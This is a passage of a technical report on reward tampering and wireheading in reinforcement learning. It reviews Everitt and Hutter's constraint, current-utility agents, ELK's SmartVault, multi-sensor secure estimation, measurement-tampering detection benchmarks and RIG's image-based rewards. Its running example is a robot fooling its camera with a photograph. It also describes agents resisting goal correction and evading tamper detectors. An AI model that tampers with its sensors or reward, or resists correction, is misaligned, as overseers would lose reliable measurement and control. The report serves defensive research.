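Theorem 14 gives the general result. Under the constraint, the probability the agent expects to assign to each utility function after seeing the reward equals its prior probability, because the matching factors B(r | s) and C(r | s) cancel in Bayes' formula. The value of an action becomes

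V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

and the reward no longer appears in it. The agent can still learn from the reward it actually sees, but it cannot plan to see a particular one.

The constraint allows some tampering. In the neutral position, both utilities predict a reward of 0, so a sensor fixed at 0 satisfies the constraint there. Everitt and Hutter also list this delusion, and one that swaps −1 and 1, as permitted when the agent loses. This appears to be a mistake, because neither delusion keeps the probabilities in the lost position at 2/3 and 1/3, as their definition requires. It does not affect the theorem or the values above.

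### How far the 2016 results reach

The constraint is appealing because the designer needs only to query the agent for probabilities. The designer doesn't have to list the actions that count as tampering, or find the agent's belief about its own sensors inside its state representation, which Everitt and Hutter consider hard for any opaque representation, such as a neural network's. But B and C must agree wherever the sensor is intact, and they leave open how to guarantee this in general.

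For small problems, Everitt and Hutter propose working backwards from a few states known to be free of tampering. In the chess example, one trustworthy lost position would be enough, because the predicted rewards there, −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, give C(u₁) and C(u₂) directly. A neutral position would not help, because both functions predict 0.

Everitt and Hutter tested the method on a toy problem with 20 states, each pairing one of five inner states with one of four delusion functions. One delusion function left the reward unchanged, one reversed its sign, one always returned −3 and one always returned 3. The problem had seven possible rewards, from −3 to 3, and ten candidate utility functions. The reward maximizer always chose a state with the delusion that returned 3. The constrained agent recovered C(u) to high precision from two well-chosen honest states, and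 under most settings the constraint allowed it to choose only states without delusion. Both agents could move directly to any state, and the experimenters supplied a correct description of what each delusion did. The experiment therefore checks the algebra but does not show that an agent could learn such a B from camera images.

The results also cover only one action and one reward. Over many steps, the agent could keep its current C(u) fixed and maximize expected utility under it, but then it would never learn. If it updated C(u) after each reward, its goal would keep changing, which would give it a motive to block its own learning, as Hibbard describes in his book. Everitt and Hutter's agent avoids this problem in the one-step case because it is designed to maximize expected utility under the C(u) it will have after the update.

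Everitt and Hutter ask whether the constraint could be relaxed so that B and C need to agree only on average over the states an action might lead to. A later example from Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, suggests caution. An agent plays white or black in a chess game depending on a coin toss. It is normally rewarded if its own side wins, but before the toss it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, the chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half, so the agent's expected belief about its reward function does not change. It still has an incentive to switch, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, under which the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions cannot alter. Learning then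 works like ordinary Bayesian updating about those facts.

### Tampering with the reward function and with its inputs

The 2021 version of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* extends the analysis to many steps. Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams, in which nodes stand for the agent's actions, the rewards and the variables between them, and arrows stand for causal influence. An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions through that variable to a reward. The method can therefore rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, since a path shows only that the incentive is possible.

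One such path runs from an action to the later reward function, and then to later rewards. In the paper's grid world, the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The agent's designers want diamonds there, but the reward function initially gives more reward for rocks. The agent can correct the function by visiting the user, or change the reward for rocks or diamonds directly by stepping on two special tiles. An ordinary reward maximizer sets both rewards to 1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

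The remedy is current-utility optimization, which the paper calls current-RF optimization and traces to Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting programs. An agent choosing at step k scores every later state S_t with the reward function it has now, Θ_k, instead of the one it will have by then, Θ_t:

- ordinary agent: Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)
- current-utility agent: Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

Suppose the jug robot could edit its scoring program to output 1 at every step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, the edited program would give a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the highest possible. The present program would give a score of 0 to a future in which the robot makes the edit and leaves the jug empty. In their paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues call agents "hedonistic" if they judge the future by their future utility, and prove that always switching to a utility of 1 is an optimal policy for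 such agents.

Current-utility agents may differ in how they plan for changes to their goal. Some account for the fact that a later reward function would change how they act, which gives them a reason to protect the present one. In the grid world, such an agent avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. Others plan as if the present function would govern all their later actions, even though it may not. They neither seek nor resist correction, and in the grid world they eventually gather diamonds as intended. Protecting the goal helps only if the goal is right. An agent that protects its goal may also remove its own tendency to explore if exploring lowers the utility it expects.

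Even for agents that do not protect their goal, the result requires the reward to depend only on the state and the reward function to be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could see an agent's goal, the agent might change it to persuade them that it would cooperate. For protective agents, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise, an agent might alter its goal to learn something from the user's reaction. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, point out that the earlier work on current-utility optimization did not evaluate the idea in practice, a gap their method, MCVL, is meant to fill.

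None of this stops the photograph from working, because it fools the scoring program without changing it. In the diagram, this kind of tampering follows the path from the action through the sensor to the observation and then to the reward. Everitt and colleagues analyse two remedies for tampering with inputs.

One approach is to compute the reward from the entire history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, a reward function can give reward only while the history matches that policy. For the jug robot, the history would have to show it opening the tap and never lifting the photograph. This proves that a safe reward function exists, but Everitt and Hutter concede that a designer who knew such a policy could simply program it. A useful reward function would have to recognize a completed task however the robot did it. It would also need protection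 from the agent, because a history-based function cannot penalize anything after the agent has replaced it.

The paper formalizes the other remedy, Hibbard's, as a reward computed from the agent's belief state. A belief state is a summary of the history that the agent uses to predict future observations. It can be a probability distribution over hidden states or the internal state of a recurrent neural network, so a latent reward in a world model with memory can be of this kind. A belief state never contains more information than the history, but it may be much easier to use.

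An agent that plans as if its model will not change has no reason to influence later versions of that model, provided the reward function is fixed and the model is private. An agent that does anticipate changes may resist further training to preserve its model. Changing the reward function to match each new version of the model would remove this conflict. If the goal is given as an image, an obvious way to try this is to re-encode the image after each update, but that succeeds only if the new goal vector represents the same goal as the old one. As with Hibbard's agent, the remedy also works only if the belief state tracks the task and the reward function reads it correctly.

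### Five conditions for a protected goal

Neither theory lists the conditions a learned system would have to meet. The following five are this report's synthesis of Hibbard's construction and the work of Everitt and his co-authors.

| Condition | What it requires | The jug robot if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | The model has different states for "the world changed" and "the sensor was altered" | A full jug and a photograph of one are the same state |
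| Binding | The goal is attached to the part of the model that stands for the world | The model represents the empty jug, but the goal is about the image |
| Action-aware inference | The agent's belief about the world takes its own tampering into account | The robot covers the lens and concludes that the jug is full |
| Fixed evaluation | Future states are scored by the model and goal held now | The robot changes its scoring so that an empty jug counts as full |
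| Independent learning | The model is trained to predict accurately, not to raise the agent's return, on data that show what tampering does | Training favours a model in which every jug looks full |

Writing the state as a pair (š, d) gives different states to situations that differ in š or d. If a model represents two situations by the same state, no function of its states can score them differently. In Hibbard's first example, the agent's model has different states for situations that look the same to the agent, because it includes environment variables that the agent doesn't observe.

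The premise u(š, d) = u(š) provides binding, and Example 23 shows what happens without it. Hibbard reaches the same requirement when considering how to design an agent, because his agent must match a description of the goal to the right variable in its learned model.

Action-aware inference is a condition on B(š | a), the only belief remaining in Theorem 22. A model can have separate states for a full jug and a covered lens and still infer the wrong one after the robot lifts the photograph. Hibbard avoids this error by having his agent infer the state from a history that includes its actions. In the table of three actions above, action-aware inference keeps the value of covering the lens at 0.05 instead of 1.

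The 2016 theorem implicitly assumes fixed evaluation, since it covers a single step and uses the same u and B throughout. Over many steps, fixed evaluation has to be an explicit requirement, which current-utility optimization meets for the goal. The analysis of belief-based rewards extends the requirement to the model, because changing either the goal or the model can change the score of the same situation. The model can still learn under this condition, as long as the agent cannot gain by choosing what the model will learn.

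Neither proof assumes independent learning. Everitt and Hutter take B as given, while Hibbard selects the model for its fit to the history and its brevity. But without independent learning, the other conditions are unlikely to hold for long in a learned model. Suppose one encoder distinguishes full jugs from empty ones and gives the robot an average latent reward of 0.9, while another maps every image to the goal vector and gives it 1. Training that adjusts the encoder to raise the latent reward will favour the second, and the robot will then get a reward of 1 without using a photograph. Training for accurate prediction would reject the second encoder, because it discards everything needed to predict the next image. Accurate prediction is still not enough if the data contain no examples of tampering, as Hibbard's second example illustrates.

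If a system fails one of these conditions, the theoretical argument that it would have no reason to wirehead no longer applies. The system still may not wirehead, because it may never come across a photograph or its policy may be too weak to exploit one.

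## The diamond vault: telling a tampered sensor from a changed world

An agent can tell a tampered sensor from a changed world only if its model has different states for a full jug and a photograph of one. Hibbard's agent learned such a model because it saw the cycle resume when it switched the delusion box off. Other agents may get no such clue, and it isn't obvious that data from an agent's own sensors always contain enough information to make the distinction. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), posed this difficulty as a problem about a diamond in a vault.

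### A predictor and its reporter

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond with so many sensors and actuators that an AI system, rather than a person, has to operate it. The system uses a predictor, a learned model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted footage that model rates highest. Some of these actions may put a fake diamond on the pedestal or interfere with the camera, and the footage will look just as good as if the real diamond were safe.

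The predictor learns only from footage, but Christiano and colleagues argue that it must represent more than that. If it predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a robber is going to tamper with the camera, its internal variables must somehow reflect the tampering. They therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, such as footage from a weak AI whose attempts at tampering are obvious. They hope it will also answer correctly when the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow.

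Two different reporters would give the same answers in this training, and so have the same training error, as long as people judge every training case correctly. The direct translator reads its answer from the variables in which the predictor represents the diamond. The human simulator infers what a person would conclude from the predicted footage and the actions. Their answers differ only when the tampering would fool a person, in which case the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. If some labels are wrong, training would favor the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes and the direct translator doesn't.

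Better data would not necessarily rule out a reporter that simulates a human onlooker. If the vault's operator labels the footage, the labels will cover tricks that an onlooker would miss. But a reporter that simulates a more careful onlooker, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would fit those labels too. If AI assistants taught people more about the world, the reporter would then simulate better-informed people. Christiano and colleagues also consider searching directly for the change in human understanding that would let people predict the footage best. But the resulting picture of the world might have no variable for diamonds, and then nobody could use it to label where the diamond is.

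Another proposal, described in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, constrains the reporter itself by rewarding it for being sensitive to what is actually happening. If the footage is identical in two worlds, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has hacked the camera, a human simulator has to give the same answers in both. But a sensitive reporter could still give wrong answers, because it could be reacting to some other difference between the two worlds.

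Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails. Their argument therefore shows that more than one reporter fits the training data, and they say it isn't obvious which one training would produce.

### Two beliefs about one image

The jug example puts numbers on the gap between what an image suggests and what the robot has reason to believe. Suppose an encoder sees only single images. In its training data, 99 of every 100 images of a full jug show a real full jug, and the remaining one shows a photograph in front of an empty jug. The best estimate from the image alone is then:

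P(full | image) = 99 / (99 + 1) = 0.99

Now the robot puts up the photograph itself. Beforehand, it gave the jug a probability of 0.1 of being full. With the photograph in place, the camera shows a full jug whether or not there is any water, so the image has a probability of 1 in both cases. By Bayes' rule:

P(full | image, photograph placed) = (1 × 0.1) / (1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) = 0.1

The image does not change the belief. If the photograph slipped off one time in five, an empty jug would produce the image with probability 0.8 instead of 1, and the belief would rise slightly, to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.12.

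The encoder's estimate of 0.99 is correct as an average over its training data, but a policy that learns to use photographs changes that average. Retraining the encoder on new images doesn't solve this. If half of the new images that appear to show a full jug are of photographs, the retrained encoder will give every such image 0.5, which is too high for the photographs and too low for the real jugs. Telling them apart requires inference that takes the policy's actions into account, which an encoder of single images cannot do.

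### Two models that predict every image

The calculation of 0.1 assumed that the robot's model already contains the correct rule that a photograph hides the jug without changing the water. A learned model has to infer this rule from images.

Suppose the photograph sticks to the lens and never comes off. Under one possible model, the covering model, the photograph blocks the view and the water stays as it was. Under another, the filling model, raising the photograph fills the jug, which then stays full. Both models predict with certainty that the camera will show a full jug from then on, whatever the robot does. But the probability that the jug is full is 0.1 under the covering model and 1 under the filling model.

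Two models are observationally equivalent if they give every sequence of observations the same probability under every sequence of actions. Bayes' rule then never changes the ratio between their probabilities. If the robot's prior makes the covering model a thousand times as probable as the filling model, the ratio will still be a thousand to one after a million images, so the choice between them depends entirely on the prior. A prior that favors short programs, like Hibbard's, could easily favor the wrong model here, because the filling model needs one variable for the jug and the covering model needs another for the lens. A prior that reflects experience with other objects could do better, since paper held in front of a container doesn't normally fill it.

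If the photograph can come off, the robot can learn more. It raises the photograph in front of an empty jug, takes it down again and sees an empty jug, where the filling model predicted a full one. The filling model can survive only with an extra variable that stores the old water level and restores it when the photograph comes down:

| Action | Camera image | Covering model: water | Extended filling model: water | Extended filling model: stored level |
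|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| raise the photograph | full | empty | full | empty |
| take it down | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| raise it again | full | empty | full | empty |
| open the tap | full | full | full | full |
| take it down | full | full | full | full |

The stored level matches the covering model's water level at every step, so the two models are the same mechanism with different labels. Both now have different states for a full jug and a photograph of one. When the agent can undo the tampering, and has done so during training, any model that predicts the images accurately must therefore have different states for the two.

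It does not force the goal to bind to the right variable. As with Hibbard's agent, a goal given as a picture of a full jug could match the wrong variable, here "water" in the extended filling model, and the photograph would then satisfy the goal.

Including the right experience in the data also doesn't guarantee that training will make good use of it. *DWM* (Zhang, Du et al., 2026) studies latent world models, which predict the next latent state from earlier latent states and actions. In one task, the agent pushes a block that also slides under gravity. Plans based on a standard model succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 94% in the same task without gravity. Mixing in 30% of frames with no action, which show the effect of gravity alone, did not improve success, which was 30%. An extra training objective that separates what the action causes from what would happen anyway raised success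 by an average of 13.1 percentage points across three tasks. Gravity is not tampering, and planning success is only an indirect measure of what a model represents. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a few episodes with a photograph would be enough.

### How many sensors it takes

A second camera that the photograph doesn't cover would refute both filling models immediately, because it would go on showing an empty jug. Control theorists have worked out how far this remedy reaches. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, consider a linear system with p sensors:

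x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

The vector x is the state, the matrix A moves it forward by one step, and the matrix C turns it into the p sensor readings y. An attacker adds the errors e, which can take any value on up to q sensors and are 0 on the rest. The estimator knows A and C but doesn't know which sensors the attacker controls.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that the estimator can always recover the state if and only if any two different initial states would produce different honest readings on more than 2q sensors over the period of observation. To see why 2q sensors are not enough, suppose the honest readings for states a and b differ on only 2q sensors, and divide those sensors into two groups of q. If the true state is a, the attacker can make group 1 show what b would produce. If the true state is b, the attacker can make group 2 show what a would produce. In both cases,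 group 1 matches b and group 2 matches a, so the estimator receives the same data and cannot tell which state is the true one.

The condition holds exactly when the readings still determine the state after any 2q sensors are removed. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013), by Shoukry and Tabuada, calls this kind of property sparse observability and concludes that correct recovery is impossible once an attacker controls half or more of the sensors. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) compares the property to an error-correcting code, in which valid messages must differ in enough places for the receiver to correct errors. For example, if five sensors still determine the state after any three are removed, but not always after four, the estimator can tolerate one corrupt sensor (2 × 1 ≤ 3) but not two (2 × 2 > 3).

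If every camera can show the water level by itself, p cameras can tolerate q corrupt ones only if p is greater than 2q. One camera therefore tolerates none, and neither do two, because if they disagree there is no way to tell which is right. Three cameras can tolerate one corrupt camera because the other two form a majority. A longer recording from a single camera doesn't help, because the attacker can corrupt all of it.

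Unlike this estimator, the jug robot knows which camera it covered, so it can ignore that camera and rely on the others. If there are no others, it can use its earlier belief and the usual effects of its actions, such as the 0.9 probability that opening the tap fills the jug. Fawzi and colleagues mention that prior knowledge could narrow down the possible states, but don't pursue this.

The robot is also worse off than the theorem's estimator, which is given A and C. The robot has to learn what its camera measures from the camera itself. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends sparse observability to nonlinear systems, which are closer to a real camera, but it still assumes that the equations for the system and its sensors are known.

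Extra cameras also protect the goal only if the reward combines them properly. Suppose three cameras watch an empty jug, and each contributes a score of 1 if it shows a full jug and 0 otherwise. Covering one camera with a photograph of a full jug raises the reward from 0 to 1/3 if the reward is the average score, but leaves it at 0 if the reward follows the majority. The cameras also aren't independent if one large photograph can cover them all. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, but they don't want to depend on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all, and they consider it dangerous to need more and more sensors as protection against one's own AI.

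### Trusted examples and the measurement tampering benchmark

Trusted examples, in which people are sure what happened, could also help to choose between models. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests this idea on language models with four datasets. Each dataset has a trusted part, where every measurement agrees with the truth, and an untrusted part, where some measurements are misleading and the training labels don't mark which ones. An example in which all measurements indicate success is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it didn't. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

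One of the datasets represents the diamond vault in short Python programs. The vault is a list that at first contains a diamond object. A "protector" and a "robber" run code that may change it, and three measurements then record the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the protector rewrites the functions that report the shine and the contents, and the robber later removes the diamond but leaves a rock of the same hardness. Each version of the dataset has 5,000 trusted training programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake positives and 40% are real positives.

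Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then searched its internal activations for information about the diamond, mostly using simple linear classifiers called probes. Their most promising method uses evidence from failed tampering. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras, the recordings won't match. They trained a probe to recognize such inconsistent measurements, then applied it to cases where every measurement indicates success. They trained another probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fake positives would look the strangest. A third method, exclusion fine-tuning, retrained the model to predict the overall result, leaving the untrusted positives out of the training data for that prediction.

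On the diamond programs, with a 350-million-parameter model, these methods scored 0.93, 0.91 and 0.89. The paper is inconsistent about whether its methods come close to a probe trained on the true labels. Its summary table lists four that do, but according to its account of the results, none of them does.

The results on the other datasets were weaker. On stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors, the probe for inconsistent measurements was again the best method but far from perfect. It also beat the simple baselines on an artificial text-editing task. None of the new methods beat the baselines on the task of judging whether a program is correct. Failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in the text-editing and program-correctness datasets, which Roger and colleagues think makes them considerably less realistic.

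A robot with one camera could still use this kind of evidence, because a video contains many bits of information. For example, a crooked photograph might show its edge. A perfectly placed photograph would leave no such trace in the image, so the method would depend on the model having learned from clumsier attempts.

Even a good detector may not be good enough to serve as a reward. Roger and colleagues set a threshold intended to let through 5% of the fake positives, and the probe for inconsistent measurements let through 3.8%. Suppose an agent can try 50 different fakes, each with an independent 3.8% chance of passing. The probability that at least one passes is then 1 − 0.962⁵⁰, or about 0.86. The benchmark doesn't test this, because its datasets are fixed and nothing in the experiment tries to evade the detectors. The detectors also need several reliable measurements, and a reader commenting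 on the accompanying post, *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, objects that such measurements cannot be constructed for most of the important tasks.

Related work looks for any unusual internal activity, without assuming that measurements disagree. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models trained to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. It fitted a detector to the models' internal activity on Alice's easy questions, then tested whether the detector could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's by how far the activity on each deviated from that pattern.

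Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that such detectors were partly recognizing the names Alice and Bob. They replaced each with 16 names and tested the detectors on names that were not in the trusted examples. Detection got worse or stayed the same on every dataset except modular addition. Their best detector had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. Trusted examples can therefore help expose a misleading signal, but how well they do this depends heavily on the model and the task.

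### Representing the photograph and attaching the goal to the water

There is a good argument that a capable model would represent tampering separately from real changes in the world anyway. To predict what a camera will show over a long period, a model needs to track whether something is covering the lens, and a model with broad experience would also know what photographs are. Roger and colleagues expect that simply asking a large language model for the truth would solve at least some of their datasets. They doubt this would work where the model can extract more from the data than people can, because the answer might then reflect what people would believe about the diamond.

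Information can also affect a model's internal probabilities without appearing in its answers. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered the answers of 19 language models while they were writing them. In every model, surprisal, a measure of how improbable the text is according to the model, rose after the change. Yet almost none of the models reported any interference, and those that did mention something odd attributed it to an innocent cause such as a typo. The experimenters tampered with the models' output, so the result is only an analogy for an agent that tampers with its own sensors.

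The same gap can exist between a latent state and a latent reward. Suppose a world model represents the jug scene perfectly with 100 numbers, each 0 or 1. One stands for the water, one for the photograph, and 98 for the appearance of the image. All 98 appearance numbers differ between a full and an empty jug. The goal vector comes from a real full jug in plain view, and the reward falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the squared distance to that vector grows from 0 to 99.

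| Situation | Numbers that differ from the goal | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| full jug, clear lens | 0 | 1 |
| empty jug, clear lens | 99 | 0 |
| empty jug behind the photograph | 2 | 0.98 |

The model has a separate state for the photograph and correctly represents the jug as empty, but the photograph still gets almost the full reward. In Everitt and Hutter's bound on how much tampering can change the utility, ε is at least 0.98. A reward based only on the number for the water would give the photograph 0, but someone would have to find that number among the 100, and a search may find the wrong one. *Prizes for ELK proposals* warns of this problem in the case of the vault, where looking for any mapping between the AI's variables and human concepts may produce the human simulator.

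A trusted example of an empty jug behind a photograph of a full one, with a reward of 0, would rule out a goal based on appearance alone. At least two goals would remain, "the jug is full" and "the image shows a full jug and there is no photograph". Neither gives the robot a reason to use the photograph. But if the robot later learned to replace the image file directly, the second goal would reward it for that.

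## RIG: reward as the distance between encoded images

For many robots that learn from camera images, a person supplies a picture of the desired outcome, and the reward depends only on how closely the camera's current view resembles it. Nair, Pong and colleagues introduced an early system of this kind, reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018), and many later systems build on it. RIG needs no instruments to track objects and no hand-written reward function, so a physical robot can train on images alone.

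### The algorithm

RIG encodes images with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that learn together. The encoder turns an image o into a normal distribution q over latent vectors z, and the decoder turns a vector back into an image. Training maximizes

E[log p(o | z)] − β · KL(q(z | o) ‖ p(z))

The expectation is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from z. The KL term measures how far q lies from a standard normal distribution p(z), and β, which RIG sets to 5, determines how heavily that counts. RIG uses the mean of q as the latent state, written φ(o) here. The algorithm then runs as follows:

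1. Collect images while the arm moves at random (100 images for a simulated reaching task, 10,000 for the other simulated tasks).
2. Train the VAE on these images, and fit a normal distribution to their encodings.
3. At the start of each episode, draw a random vector from that distribution as the "imagined" goal z_g, and let the policy try to reach it.
4. Reward each step with the negative distance −‖φ(o) − z_g‖, where o is the image that follows the action.
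5. Relabel stored steps with other goals, recompute their rewards and train the policy on them.
6. Every few episodes, refit the VAE on a mixture of the initial images and those the robot has seen since.

Relabeling works because the goal affects the reward but not what the actions do. From a push that missed its target, the robot can still learn how to move the puck to where it ended up. Half of RIG's training goals are fresh random vectors, and half are encodings of images from later in the same episode. After training, the user supplies a goal image o_g, and its encoding φ(o_g) becomes the goal.

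In simulated reaching and pushing, RIG performed nearly as well as an "oracle" that received the true positions of objects. With two pucks it did better than the oracle, probably because the oracle's reward had local optima. On a physical arm, RIG learned to reach in about 10,000 samples, or an hour, and to push a puck in about 25,000. Over 15 trials, the puck ended up an average of 4.5 cm from its target, versus 14.9 cm for a baseline that compared raw pixels.

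For the physical pushing task, Nair and colleagues did not know the puck's true position during training, so their learning curve plots the latent reward. They measured the puck's final distance by hand. If the arm had learned to produce a high-reward camera image without pushing the puck to its goal, the curve would still have risen, and only the hand measurement would have revealed the problem.

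### Why this reward is observation-based

For a given goal image, RIG's reward is

r = −‖φ(o) − φ(o_g)‖

When the encoder and goal image are fixed, RIG's reward depends only on the observed image o, because the distance is computed from the encoder's output and the encoder's only input is o. The same is true of any scoring rule f applied to any encoder φ of single images, since f(φ(o)) is a function of o. RIG's reward is therefore an observation-based utility, and it does not prevent wireheading through a delusion box.

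Even a better encoder must map identical images to the same vector, so it can't distinguish the goal from a photograph that produces the same image. It may also map different images to the same vector, which can add to the images that satisfy the goal. Matching the goal pixel for pixel would require a perfect photograph, but RIG's reward is almost as high for any image whose encoding is near the goal's. Nair and colleagues also warn that the VAE may produce "arbitrary encodings" for images from parts of the environment it was never trained on, and some of those could be near the goal's encoding by accident.

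RIG assumes that the current image contains everything about the past that matters for the future, and Nair and colleagues suggest adding memory where this is false. *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (2019) suggests something similar, but states its objective as changing the world until the observation matches the goal observation. If the goal observation showed a full jug, a robot could meet this objective by holding a photograph of one up to its camera.

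According to the survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), latent-goal rewards either fall with distance, as in RIG, or equal 1 whenever the distance is below a threshold. To see how strong the incentive can be, suppose the jug robot gets 1 for every step on which the picture matches, with a discount factor of 0.95. If the match begins after k steps and lasts, the return is 0.95ᵏ/(1 − 0.95). Many current benchmarks instead give −1 per step until the goal is reached and 0 afterwards, which lowers the return by 20 for every k.

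| Action | Steps until the picture matches | Return with 1 per matching step | Return with −1 per step until the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| open the tap | 10 | about 12 | about −8 |
| put up the photograph | 1 | 19 | −1 |

The photograph scores about 7 higher under both conventions. Any discount factor between 0 and 1 gives the same ranking, because both actions lead to the same picture and the photograph produces it sooner.

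RIG's policy doesn't plan, so it would have to come across the photograph by chance, but relabeling could help it learn from a single accident. If the robot lifts the photograph while pursuing an unrelated goal, RIG may relabel that episode with the encoding of the resulting image, which is also the encoding of a full jug. The policy then learns from the episode as a successful example of how to reach "full jug". None of RIG's tasks included anything like a photograph, so its good results are not evidence that it wouldn't exploit one.

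### Three places to compute a latent reward

An agent with memory has other latent states from which it could compute a reward. Murphy distinguishes three quantities in his general picture of an agent:

- the encoded current frame, e′ = E(o′)
- the predicted state, ẑ = P(z, a), which the agent computes from its previous state z and its action a before the next image arrives
- the belief, z′ = U(ẑ, e′), which corrects the prediction with the new image

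The belief can depend on the whole history of observations and actions. If the robot has just lifted the photograph, P can predict that the lens is covered and the water level hasn't changed, and U can keep that estimate when the image of a full jug arrives. A reward based on the water level in this belief would give a return of 0 for lifting the photograph and still give about 12 for opening the tap.

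The five conditions from Everitt and Hutter's proofs and Hibbard's design apply differently to the three quantities:

| Condition | Encoded current frame | Belief from history | Predicted state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | no, when the images are identical | yes, if training makes the belief keep the difference | yes, on the same terms |
| Binding | no, since only the image is represented | yes, if the goal refers to the water | yes, if the goal refers to the water |
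| Action-aware inference | no | yes, if actions enter the update | yes, if the model predicts tampering correctly |
| Fixed evaluation | yes, with a frozen encoder and goal | yes, with a frozen model and goal | yes within one plan, which uses the present model and goal |
| Independent learning | yes | yes | yes |

"Yes" means only that a design can meet the condition. In *ROLL*, Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) tested a reward with memory on tasks where a robot arm hides the puck it is pushing. Their system extracts the moving object from each image, encodes it, and feeds the result to a recurrent network that remembers earlier frames. During training, they remove part of the object from some frames and train the network to produce the same vectors as it would for the intact frames.

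To test this, Wang and colleagues removed 85% of the puck's pixels from a frame and estimated its position from the latent vector. The error was about 1 cm with the memory trained on gaps, 2.2 cm with a memory not trained on them, and 3.1 cm with the single-frame encoder. Earlier frames can therefore correct for a blocked view. But a photograph gives the network false evidence rather than missing evidence. The network takes only images as input, not the robot's actions, so it has no direct information that the robot has just lifted something.

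*ROLL* also shows that a reward for resemblance can go wrong even when the camera works normally. Its baseline was *Skew-Fit* (2019), a successor to RIG that explores a wider range of goals and learned to open a real door with 95% success. When the goal image showed the arm and the puck in different places, *Skew-Fit* in *ROLL*'s tests often moved the arm to its place in the image and ignored the puck. It did so because the arm accounts for much of what the encoder represents. This isn't wireheading, since nothing interfered with the measurement.

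Computing the reward on predicted states doesn't guarantee protection either. In *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021) trained a policy called LEXA on sequences imagined by a recurrent world model. In one version, the reward was the cosine similarity between the model's state and a state inferred from the goal image. When the scene contained objects, this reward produced policies that ignored them, much as *Skew-Fit*'s policies did.

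LEXA's other reward uses a learned estimate of how many steps separate two situations. Before computing it, Mendonca and colleagues convert each imagined state into a predicted image encoding to remove "extra recurrent information". This is a sensible way to compare an imagined state with a single goal image, but it removes the information in which the model could have recorded that the robot covered the lens. The reward therefore depends again on what the camera would show, even though the agent has a world model.

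### How the policy changes its own reward

RIG refits its encoder on images that depend partly on the policy's actions, so the policy affects what later rewards measure. Nair and colleagues also tested a version with no initial image collection, in which the VAE trained every 3,000 steps on all the images collected while running the policy. This version learned good policies, but all the training data for its reward came from the robot's own behavior.

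Suppose an encoder can keep only one number per image and keeps the feature that varies most. At first, half of the images show a full jug. If full counts as 1 and empty as 0, the jug's state has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The arm's position has a variance of 0.1, so the encoder keeps the jug's state. After the robot learns to use the photograph, 99% of its new images show a full jug, and the variance of the jug's state falls to 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. An encoder refitted on those images keeps the arm's position instead. The robot can then get the full reward without the photograph, even when the jug is empty, by putting its arm in the right place.

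A robot that really filled the jug every time would cause the same change, because nearly all its images would also show a full jug. RIG helps prevent this by mixing old and new images. With equal parts of each, about a quarter of the images show an empty jug, the variance is 0.19, and the encoder still represents the jug.

LEXA's learned distance has a similar weakness because it depends on the policy that produces the training data. While the robot uses the tap, an image of an empty jug is about ten steps from an image of a full one. After the robot has learned to use the photograph, the two images are one step apart, so an empty jug counts as almost at the goal before the robot has done anything.

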